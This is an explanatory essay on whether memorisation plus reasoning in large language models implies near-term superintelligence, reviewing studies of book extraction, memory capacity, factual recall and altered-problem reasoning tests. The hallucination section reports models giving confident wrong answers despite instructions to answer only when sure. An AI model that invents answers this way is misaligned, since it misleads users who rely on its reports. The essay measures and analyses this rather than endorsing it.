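# Does memorisation plus reasoning in large language models imply near-term superintelligence?

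## The argument, its premises and its terms

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. These models hold far more written knowledge than anyone could read in a lifetime, and since late 2024 they have also become good at working through hard problems step by step. Some people infer that AI that remembers nearly everything and can also reason should soon become superintelligent, meaning at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This inference depends on several separate claims, and people who reject the conclusion do not all reject the same one.

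### How a language model is made

A neural network passes data through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight, and whatever a trained model has retained is stored in its weights. Developers begin with pretraining, in which they feed the network a very large corpus of text. The network predicts the next small piece of text at every point, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right prediction more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

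Memorisation means storing particular content in the weights during pretraining, such as a poem, the date of a battle or the statement of a theorem, so that the model can later reproduce or recall it. This makes models useful but also hard to test. If a test's questions or answers were in the training corpus, the model's score comes out too high, a problem that researchers call contamination.

Then comes post-training, in which developers refine the model on chosen examples and reward it for answers that people prefer. The part that matters most here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem, an automatic check accepts or rejects the answer, and training makes attempts like the accepted ones more probable. In mathematics the check may compare the result with a known answer, and in programming it may run a suite of tests. *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper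 on generating training problems, gives the quantity that RLVR maximises:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta}(x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta}(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here x is the problem, y is an attempt at it, and π_θ is the model in training. The reward r is 1 if the attempt passes the check and 0 otherwise. The second term is a penalty, in which D_KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself, and β sets the penalty's weight.

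In the most common version of the method, the model makes a batch of attempts at each problem and the algorithm compares each attempt's score with the batch average. Suppose two of eight attempts pass and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25, so (before a rescaling step) each success is 0.75 above it and each failure 0.25 below, and the weights change to make the successful attempts more likely. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a critical failure of the method. RLVR therefore depends on tasks whose results a machine can score reliably and with little computation, and on a model that already sometimes succeeds at them.

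Models trained this way write out intermediate text, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example, adapted from real outputs, of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it and sits dry until someone drowns it. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and then found a justification for every line. A reasoning model tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. For this argument, reasoning means reaching an answer through intermediate steps that also work on problems the model has not seen. The disputes are about whether the steps do work on unseen problems, since a model could also produce text that looks like steps by copying solutions from its training data.

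Once training ends, the weights stay fixed while people use the model. A conversation changes only what is in the context window, the limited stretch of text that the model can take into account at once. A model can pick up a task from a manual or a few examples in that window (in-context learning), but it loses what it learned when the text is removed. Continual learning would mean acquiring lasting new skills and knowledge after deployment, as an employee does over a year in a job. Developers release updated versions and connect models to databases of recent facts, but the deployed model gains no lasting skill from being used.

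### Where the question comes from

The question behind the argument began as a doubt that Dwarkesh Patel raised in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, an interview that the Dwarkesh Podcast released on 8 August 2023. He asked Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, why models that had memorised nearly all human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel said that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two separate things cause the same symptom and see that this pointed to a cure.

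Amodei replied, "I don't really have an answer to that", but guessed that drawing such connections probably takes both factual knowledge and a fairly high level of skill, and that the models of 2023 had plenty of knowledge but not quite enough skill. He thought biology looked promising because a biologist needs to know a great many things, whereas a physicist has to think up a formula. Earlier in the conversation, he had explained why a model that predicts text might learn more than facts. It has to produce the sum to continue "two plus two equals", and it has to track what Mary believes to continue a story in which Chuck removes an object while she is out of the room.

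The economist Alex Tabarrok reposted the question in February 2025, in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question*. Tabarrok's quip in 2023 had been that the models had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them". By 2025 Tabarrok was less sure of that, and passed on Patel's report that nobody had given a good answer. (The essayist Gwern Branwen later proposed one: models do nothing like daydreaming.)

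A related debate took place on the forum LessWrong. In June 2024 the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax argued, in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, that "timelines", the forum's word for how soon people expect transformative AI, should depend on whether LLMs can reason generally, which the post defines as thinking carefully, step by step, in novel situations. If they cannot, and neither larger models nor added software tools fix this, then dangerous AI would require at least one significant breakthrough beyond current methods. If they can, it becomes much more plausible to extrapolate from current trends. Eggsyntax claimed not to know which is true, and gave a 65% probability, "with high uncertainty", that the existing architecture plus tools would reach original AI research. Within months o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, did much better on block-stacking puzzles that earlier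 models had failed, and eggsyntax added a note calling this a significant reason to think that LLMs can reason generally.

Patel's question implied that if great memory and moderate intelligence suffice for discovery, and no discoveries come, then something is missing. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) points out that AI systems in mathematics now connect ideas across fields and settle problems that specialists had worked on for decades. An OpenAI system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The inference that something was missing was reasonable in 2023, but discoveries in mathematics do not show that nothing is missing elsewhere.

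### What would count as superintelligence

People who argue about superintelligence often define it differently. Patel defines it as AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is close to the definition at the start of this section. Deni Ellis Béchard, in Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, defines it as a system that exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027", sets a higher standard. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". A system could meet the first of these standards and fall well short of the last, so two forecasters may give different years without disagreeing.

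The same group also names lower levels of capability. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) covers only the work of building AI. Eli Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, place it roughly where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The automated coder is a lower level still. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, say it arrives when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

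Even careful writers conflate these. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) warns that people who quote timelines often have different events in mind, yet he counts a system that can fully automate AI research as a form of superintelligence. Such a system might be able to build a superintelligence, but it would not be one under the definition used here.

Being superhuman in some fields is a much weaker condition than any of these except the automated coder and the SAR, which are examples of it. Pocket calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for half a century. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that intelligence had turned out not to be a single scale, since models pass through the human range at different times for different tasks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting profile "jagged". This unevenness persists in OpenAI's GPT-6, which can solve Millennium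 Prize problems but "can't be my video editor", as Patel (2026) puts it in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. Further superhuman results in mathematics would not make it better at video editing. Inferring superhuman ability in all fields from superhuman ability in some therefore requires a reason to think that abilities spread from one field to another.

### A scholar who remembers everything

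Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill, from fluid intelligence, the ability to handle what is new. A scholar with average fluid intelligence who remembered everything ever written, in every language, would have far more crystallised intelligence than any human has ever had. Would that scholar be a superintelligence?

In many jobs, the scholar would look like a superintelligence. A doctor who remembered every case report would recognise diseases that colleagues see once in a career. A chemist stuck on a problem could ask the scholar whether a metallurgist had already solved it. Where expertise consists largely of having seen many cases, memory alone might put the scholar ahead of the best specialist.

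Perfect recall would not have this effect everywhere. The leading people at the front of a research field already know most of the relevant literature, and they differ from others in how well they think about the next step. An average person with perfect recall of number theory would very likely still prove no deep new theorem. A person can also remember two facts without ever considering them together. A million facts, a modest number for this scholar, make about 500 billion pairs, and considering each pair for one second, without sleep, would take some 16,000 years. Good researchers avoid such a search because they have a sense of which pairs are worth considering, and nothing in the thought experiment gives the scholar more of that sense than anyone else has.

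Some expertise is also missing from the written record. Amodei described laboratory knowledge that is in no textbook, such as recognising from the way a procedure failed that the temperature was too low. The scholar could learn this by working in a lab for a few months. An LLM with fixed weights cannot learn it in the same way, if at all, so the comparison overstates the LLM's abilities by assuming human continual learning. It also assumes human sample efficiency, which means how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given skill. Patel notes that people still master an unfamiliar video game far faster than current AI does.

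In other respects the comparison understates what a model can do. A company can run many copies of a model at once, and ten thousand copies of the scholar would get through those 500 billion pairs in about nineteen months. RLVR may also raise a model's reasoning well above the ordinary level that the story assumes. The scholar as described is not superintelligent, because ordinary reasoning is too weak for the hardest work in each field, but a scholar with an expert's reasoning, great speed and thousands of copies would come much closer. The closest published version of the argument, by Béchard in Scientific American, makes these additions. It combines human-level judgement with an immense store of information, a vast working memory and extraordinary speed. Béchard then adds the mechanism that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965, a machine clever enough to improve itself. In this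 process, now called recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better.

### The six premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Models store far more knowledge than any human.
2. They reason, and do not merely recite.
3. Knowledge and reasoning combine into more than either gives alone, including new discoveries.
4. Whatever is still missing, such as continual learning, is unnecessary for superintelligence or will come soon.
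5. Success on checkable tasks carries over to the rest of expert work, either directly or because AI takes over AI research and builds broader systems.
6. All this happens within a few years.

Only the first three premises concern memorisation and reasoning. The other three supply the conclusion's scope ("virtually all cognitive tasks") and its date, so a person could accept the first three and expect only a very good research tool. The argument also requires all six premises to be true. Someone who gives each one a 90% probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion 53% by this route, or 26% if each premise gets 80%.

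The argument is harder to refute than the multiplication suggests, because premises 4 and 5 can each be true in two ways. The second half of premise 5 could also make premise 4 true, because if LLMs lack some ability that superintelligence requires, automated researchers might find out how to supply it. In 2023 Amodei wondered in conversation with Patel whether AIs would help to train better AIs that "wrap around and solve" the areas where the first ones fell short. A commenter under *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* thought the most likely path was for LLMs to search for a design dramatically better than their own. Showing that today's models lack something is therefore not enough to refute the argument, which depends heavily on automated AI research.

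Hardly anyone denies premise 1, though people disagree about how much models store and how reliably they recall it. François Chollet, who created the ARC reasoning puzzles, denied premise 2 in 2024, arguing that LLMs only seem to reason because they have so many past problems to match against. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics, a view that counts against a strong reading of premise 3. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, rejects premise 4. A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten summarises Byrnes's view as the claim that no one can get a continual learner out of a system that learns by imitation. The same reader had since accepted the reply that, if scaling ran out, the labs would all search for a new paradigm and would find it if it existed.

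The objections to premise 5 are the most varied. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Nathan Lambert (2026) expects models to be superhuman at engineering large chip clusters within a few years, but does not expect this to make them "dramatically different in nature". Lambert led the 2024 work that introduced RLVR, so he does not underrate the method. Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, is sceptical of recursive self-improvement, the indirect half of the premise. Cindy Wu, in a post that Patel answers at length, objects that improving a score requires first having a score worth improving, and that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague concepts into measures that a system cannot game.

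The disagreement over premise 6 is about speed. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%. Neither considers the gap very large. The philosopher Dan Williams, who leans towards the sceptics, finds the same pattern more widely. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), he argues that the sceptics' strongest arguments count against the speed and scale of the change believers expect, but not its direction.

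## How much language models memorise

The word "store" in the first premise covers several abilities. A model may reproduce a passage word for word, which researchers call verbatim memorisation. It may recall a fact to answer a question that shares no wording with the text it learned from. It may also carry out a procedure, such as long division, that it saw thousands of times in training. A model can have one of these abilities without the others, so it might recite a clause of a contract and still get a question about the clause wrong.

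Memorised procedures are the hardest to recognise because they look like skill. The machine-learning researcher Varoquaux illustrates this with work by Thomas McCoy and colleagues. A model may be very good at computing (9/5)x + 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which appears all over the internet. The same model may be poor at computing (7/5)x + 31, an unfamiliar formula that is no harder. A model that had learned general multiplication and addition would do about equally well on both. The models McCoy's group tested predate today's reasoning models, which handle such calculations easily.

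### Reciting books

Researchers usually test for verbatim memorisation by extraction, which means giving a model a passage from its training text and checking whether it continues the passage exactly. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 14 open-weight models with 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. Because the developers had released the models' weights, the researchers could compute exact probabilities instead of sampling thousands of answers.

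They took 100 tokens at a time (a token is a word or part of a word, about four characters on average). The model saw the first 50, and the researchers calculated the probability that it would produce precisely the next 50:

$$p_z = \prod_{t=51}^{100} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1})$$

They repeated this every ten characters to the end of the book, and counted a passage as extracted if the probability reached 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it looks, because a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would score only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and ordinary prose is much less predictable than that. As a control, they ran the test on books published after the models' training data ended. In one 2025 novel, every passage scored less than a trillionth of the threshold, leaving aside the copyright notice and popular quotations.

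Most models had memorised very little of most books. Even Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised the most of any model in the study, could continue only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, the pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books on which Meta had trained it. The amount it had memorised varied widely between books. The passages it could continue covered about 96.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, but less than 0.4% of the fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*. The model regenerated the whole of *Harry Potter* almost perfectly when given only the opening words and some code to carry it past the chapter endings.

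Repetition explains part of this. When a model had memorised little of a book, the passages it reproduced tended to be famous quotations, which many web pages copy. Training choices must matter too, since two models of similar size, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, yielded only 3.9% and 5.8% of *The Alchemist*. The test also undercounts memorised text. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% with prompts of 800 tokens, so much of the text was in the weights but took a longer prompt to extract. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports a similar spread among commercial models, with near-verbatim recall of the same *Harry Potter* book ranging from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 92.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

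### Bits per parameter

Extraction finds only what a prompt happens to bring out. To estimate how much a model can hold in total, Morris and colleagues, in *How much can language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings. Random strings contain no grammar, facts or patterns, so anything a model learns about a particular string must be memorisation. The amount is also easy to calculate. For a string x of L tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of V, the model p_θ has memorised

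$$M(x) = L\log_2 V + \log_2 p_\theta(x)$$

bits. The first term is the number of bits needed to write the string down without help. The second term is negative, and its size is the number of bits still needed by someone who has the model. Suppose a string has 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. It takes 704 bits to write down. If the trained model cuts that to 100, it has stored 604 bits of the string.

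Adding this up over all the strings gives the model's total memory of the data set. As the data set grows, the total rises until the model reaches its capacity, then levels off. Morris and colleagues found that this capacity was proportional to the number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers), at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) had earlier estimated a lower figure in *Physics of Language Models*, about 2 bits per parameter across many sizes and shapes of network. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each one a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and city of work. They trained models on short biographies that stated these facts in varied wording and order, then calculated from each model's accuracy how many bits of fact it must have stored.

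The estimates differ because they count different things. Specifying one invented person's details takes about 47 bits, given 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 birthplaces and so on. The city of work adds no bits because the employer determines it. The biography's wording and sentence order would take another 43 bits, because each fact could be worded in 50 ways and the six sentences could appear in any order. A measure of verbatim memory would include all 90 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts, and only if the model could use them to answer questions such as "What is Anya Forger's birthday?"

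Their figure of 2 bits per parameter is also a best case, since it required about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training. After 100 exposures, the models stored only 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for useful facts at 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. Adding a special label to the start of useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two, which suggests that models can learn which sources to prioritise. Capacity per parameter also varies with the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels (arbitrary answers attached to inputs) and obtains about 0.78 bits per parameter.

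### Why a model cannot store its corpus

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters can store 252 billion bits, or 31.5 gigabytes. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, at about 4 bytes each, is 60 terabytes. That is about 1,900 times the model's capacity, which works out to roughly one-sixtieth of a bit per token. Even compressed to one bit per character, which is about the limit for English, the corpus would take up 7.5 terabytes, still far more than the model can store.

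This calculation extrapolates a long way. A 70-billion-parameter model is nearly 50 times bigger than the largest model that Morris and colleagues trained, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and nobody trains commercial models on random strings. The true constant for a large model could be quite different, but the conclusion does not depend on it. Developers commonly use 16 bits for each weight, so 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes and cannot contain more than that, however the model is trained. The compressed corpus would still be more than 50 times too big to fit.

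A model therefore has to discard most of what it reads or replace it with something shorter, and a general rule can be much shorter than the examples it covers. A table of the sums of all 16 million ordered pairs of whole numbers from 1,000 to 4,999, at about 13 bits per sum, would take up 26 megabytes, while the method of adding digit by digit and carrying fits in a few lines. Morris and colleagues saw signs of this kind of compression when they trained models on real text. The models memorised until they reached capacity, and as the data set grew past that point, they began to generalise and retained less about particular examples.

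But lack of space cannot be the whole reason that models learn rules. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on 40,000 additions of this kind, after making 5% of the answers wrong in every digit. The network had around three million weights by the usual formula, more than enough to memorise every answer, but it still learned to add. Early in training it gave the correct sums for the problems with false answers, although it had never seen the correct sum for any of them. It memorised the false answers later, and even then it added correctly on new problems.

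Du and colleagues then examined the network's layers as it produced a memorised false answer. In a middle layer, they could read off the correct first digit about half the time and the false one only about a tenth of the time. By the next layer, the false digit had replaced the correct one, so the network was computing the sum and then altering the result. In another task, about who is whose mentor, removing a step needed for reasoning also impaired the network's recall of false answers that in principle did not depend on that step. These are tiny networks, and a frontier model may work differently. Still, the result counts against treating memory and reasoning as rival explanations of what a model does, since here recall of the memorised answers relied on the reasoning.

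Compression doesn't guarantee good reasoning, because a model can also save space by dropping rare facts or by using a shortcut that works on most of its training examples but fails elsewhere.

### Gaps in recall and invented answers

Recall fails on rare facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked 201 models 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The answers were facts that nobody could work out, such as the founding year of a minor museum, or a little-known computer scientist's specialism and one of their papers. Among open-weight models, scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. On the most obscure tier the best models scored only 22–28%, and Li thinks some of their correct answers were lucky guesses.

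Li also checked whether newer models store more facts in the same number of parameters. On reasoning benchmarks, the number of parameters needed for a given performance has halved about every three and a half months. If factual knowledge had followed the same trend, scores at a fixed size would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. They rose by 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This matters for the argument because a given level of reasoning needs fewer and fewer parameters, while knowing more arbitrary facts still requires a bigger model or a way to look them up.

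Models sometimes fail to recall a fact that they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates these facts from ones the model never stored, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counts a fact as stored if the model could supply it when shown the text that led up to it. It counts a fact as known if the model correctly answered four differently worded questions about it, two of which asked for it in reverse. For instance, a model might say where Oasis played their first gig, but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

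GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without a chain of thought they could not reliably recall 25–33% of them. Reverse questions were especially hard, even though the models recognised the right answer in a multiple-choice list as easily as they did for direct questions. When the models could think before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not recall without thinking. Calderon and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of the tongue. Reasoning therefore improves recall to some extent, but it does not supply facts the model never stored. In Li's tests, thinking helped most on moderately obscure facts and did not help on the rarest. The 95–98% figure applies to facts from Wikipedia, which developers have good reason to include in training, and Li's hardest questions go well beyond Wikipedia.

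When recall fails, a model can admit it or invent something. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, measured both with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering. The models had no search tools, and their instructions were to answer only if confident. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave a wrong answer, when it could have declined or answered in part:

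$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{declined}}$$

In November 2025 GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the best accuracy, 39%. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, so it answered about half of all the questions wrongly, despite the instruction to hold back. Claude 4.1 Opus was slightly less accurate, at 36%, but declined to answer far more often, and scored higher on an index that subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones.

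Accuracy has since risen considerably. On a later version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 67%. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced questions that had become too easy or were public and so open to contamination, so newer scores are not directly comparable. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists Claude Fable 5.2 with an accuracy of 79% and an index of 67 on the revised set. The difference implies that the model gets about 12% of the questions wrong. It lacks a correct answer for only 21%, so it still invents an answer more than half the time when it does not know. Errors have become much rarer, mainly because the model knows more, but users still cannot assume that a confident answer is correct.

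### Set beside human memory

*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes a 1986 estimate by the psychologist Thomas Landauer of how much people remember. Landauer reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music, then took sensitive tests of what they had retained. After allowing for lucky guesses, he found that people stored about two bits a second, whatever the material. Over a lifetime, this comes to somewhat more than a billion bits, or a few hundred megabytes.

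The fairest comparison is with Allen-Zhu and Li's figure, since it also concerns what a learner can use. At 2 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model would hold 140 billion bits, over a hundred times Landauer's estimate. Both numbers are uncertain. Merkle gives Landauer's only to within a factor of ten, and the model's assumes 1,000 exposures to each fact and no junk data. If Landauer's figure were ten times too low and the model's ten times too high, a model of this size would hold only slightly more than a person, though the largest models probably have trillions of parameters. Landauer's estimate also leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. The title of his follow-up paper, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988), distinguishes memory from cognitive capacity. The same distinction applies to models, since a count of stored bits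 does not measure what a person or model can do with them.

Test results give a firmer reason to accept the first premise. Jackson and colleagues designed their questions so that only an expert in the field would know the answer, and no person is an expert in all 42 topics. A model that answers most of these questions from memory has broader knowledge than any human has had. But it does not necessarily know more than a specialist about the specialist's own field. For a computer scientist whose work has a few dozen citations, the best models usually cannot name both the person's field and one of their papers, though a colleague in the next office could.

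Unreliable recall hardly matters for looking things up, because a model with a search tool can find the paper. It matters more when a model reasons from memory, because errors accumulate. If an argument rests on ten recalled facts, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, there is only about a 35% chance that all ten are right. Models may also fail to combine facts they recall correctly. The premise therefore holds for the range of facts that models store, but much less for how reliably they recall them.

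## Tests of whether models reason or recite

Premise 2 is that models reason and do not merely recite. François Chollet was its best-known opponent. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes him writing in February of that year that LLMs "work via memorization and interpolation". A forum post, *Francois Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, reproduces a fuller version of the statement, in which Chollet distinguishes two abilities that people call reasoning. One is retrieving a template, such as the method taught at school for solving ax + b = c, and filling in the numbers. The other is working out that method knowing only how to add, subtract, multiply and divide.

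Chollet claimed that LLMs have the first ability and lack the second, "at least not on their own". They can interpolate between neighbouring templates, so they cope with problems that lie between ones they have seen. Chollet compared them to studious pupils who do all their homework but cannot deviate from it, and contrasted these with pupils who ignore the lesson and improvise on the test. Someone replying to the post asked why GPT-4 couldn't be the studious pupil and GPT-6 the improviser.

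The claim that models only interpolate between templates has to make predictions to be testable, because a sceptic could describe any success as interpolation after the fact. The natural prediction is that accuracy falls towards guessing as problems get further from the training data, and that writing out more steps helps little, because the model has no template for those steps. Reliable success on long, unfamiliar problems with unguessable answers would count against the claim. Failure on an unfamiliar problem is weaker evidence than it looks, since changing a problem often makes it harder for people too. Most adults would do worse at long division in base nine than in base ten, but that wouldn't show that they cannot reason.

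### Altered problems

Researchers alter problems because of contamination. Developers rarely publish their training data, and a search for exact copies of a test would miss paraphrases and translations anyway. A more practical check is to compare a model's score on the published test with its score on fresh versions of the same problems. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share c of the questions, and would get a share a of the rest right without help. Its score is

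$$s = c + (1 - c)\,a$$

If a model scores 90% on the published test and 80% on equally hard fresh problems, it has probably memorised about half the answers. But memorising half the answers would add only one point to the score of a model that gets 98% on fresh problems. So contamination inflates weak models' scores most, and a strong model may have memorised much of a test without a visible gap between its two scores.

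In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2024), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the rules of familiar tasks. They asked models to add in base nine, to predict the output of a version of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero, and to judge whether chess openings were legal when the knights and bishops had swapped starting positions. They also asked simple questions to check whether a model had understood the new rule. GPT-4 was nearly perfect at two-digit addition in base ten and much worse in base nine. Across the tasks, models usually beat chance under the changed rules but fell well short of their normal performance. The drop was smaller than we would expect if models were only reciting, but larger than we would expect if they were only reasoning.

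Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) made a smaller change in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different numbers and details. Most models lost a little accuracy. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered accuracy far more, by up to 65%, and by 17.5 points even for OpenAI's o1-preview. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total.

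In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo 2, a 13-billion-parameter model whose training corpus is public. They replaced the numbers in GSM8K problems with rarer ones, for instance by multiplying each by a prime and adding another prime, or by rewriting it as a decimal or in binary. Accuracy fell from 82.0% to 25.6%. This drop may not be due to unfamiliarity alone, because the changes also made the problems harder. For example, 178 × 46 is rarer on the internet than 15 × 3, but it is also harder for a small model to work out without a calculator.

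Stronger models can now handle altered versions of much harder problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 research problems in theoretical physics, which contributors most often wrote by modifying a calculation they had recently published. GPT-6 Astra solved 49. Some weaker models did recite, so whether LLMs recite depends on the model. One problem takes a published calculation about a black string (a stretched-out black hole) in five dimensions and asks for the four-dimensional result. With web search available, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the published formulas, which hold only in five dimensions. Astra adapted them correctly.

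### Chess positions of increasing strangeness

Chess lets researchers vary familiarity without seeing the training data, because databases of games show which positions are well known. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, built three sets of 500 positions. Each position in the first set occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. Those in the second, less familiar set come from ten random moves by each side, and none occur in the database. For the third and least familiar set, they placed both kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random, which leaves hardly any remembered opening or typical pawn structure to rely on. Each model received the position as a line of text and had to name the best move.

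The share of illegal moves rose steeply, here for two recent models on their lowest reasoning settings:

| Model | Familiar | Less familiar | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

Pleiss and colleagues regard this as their most robust evidence of a failure to generalise, and it is better evidence than the quality of the moves. A strange position may be harder to play well, but the rules are the same in all of them. Someone who had learned how a bishop moves would not forget it because the pawns looked odd. (Scattered kings probably do stand in check more often, which leaves fewer legal moves to find.)

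The settings account for some of this. In 200 of the 500 scattered positions, Claude reasoned at length in prose instead of returning only a move and a brief reason as instructed, and reached the 1,024-token limit. Pleiss and colleagues counted these answers as illegal if they contained no legal move. Without the cut-off answers, Claude's rate of illegal answers falls to 54.3%, which is still very poor. But a test that forbids thinking measures a model's immediate answers, and premise 2 is about answers reached through intermediate steps.

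They also ran GPT-5 with moderate reasoning. They measured each move by centipawn loss, a chess engine's estimate, in hundredths of a pawn, of how much the move worsens the player's position. Illegal moves counted as a loss of 1,000. With reasoning, the average loss fell by 77% in familiar positions, to about 12, and by 85% in the less familiar ones. In scattered positions it fell by 65%, to about 299, which is roughly the value of a knight or a bishop per move.

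Pleiss and colleagues infer from these results that chains of thought act mainly as "amplifiers of memorization". Part of their case is that 1,000 tokens of reasoning reduced the loss by 22.5% in familiar positions and only 3.8% in scattered ones. This comparison is skewed because GPT-5 used about 17,000 tokens on each scattered position, so even perfect play, a 100% reduction, would have come to only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens. In absolute terms, reasoning helped most in the scattered positions, where memory was least useful, saving about 550 hundredths of a pawn per move against 40 in familiar ones. A model that only recited should have gained almost nothing from reasoning about a board unlike any it had seen.

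GPT-5 used five times as many tokens on the scattered positions as on the familiar ones and played them far worse. The study has no human baseline, so it is unknown how much of that gap a human player would share. The newest model it tested dates from February 2026. The result is consistent with a model that has learned the rules but applies them unreliably when no familiar pattern helps, and that can partly make up for this by thinking longer.

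### Puzzles that grow longer

A test can also make a puzzle harder without changing its rules. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models this way on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. In that puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five discs need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the list.

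The models solved small puzzles easily with or without a chain of thought, and the chain of thought helped on medium-sized ones. Beyond some size, accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt made little difference. Many readers took these results as proof that the models had never been reasoning.

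Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which lists Claude Opus as a co-author, found faults in the test. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because under the standard rules six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, yet the scoring counted every attempt as a failure. Lawsen also pointed out that the largest towers need more moves than a model could print. When asked instead for a short program that would generate the moves for 15 discs, several models wrote a correct one.

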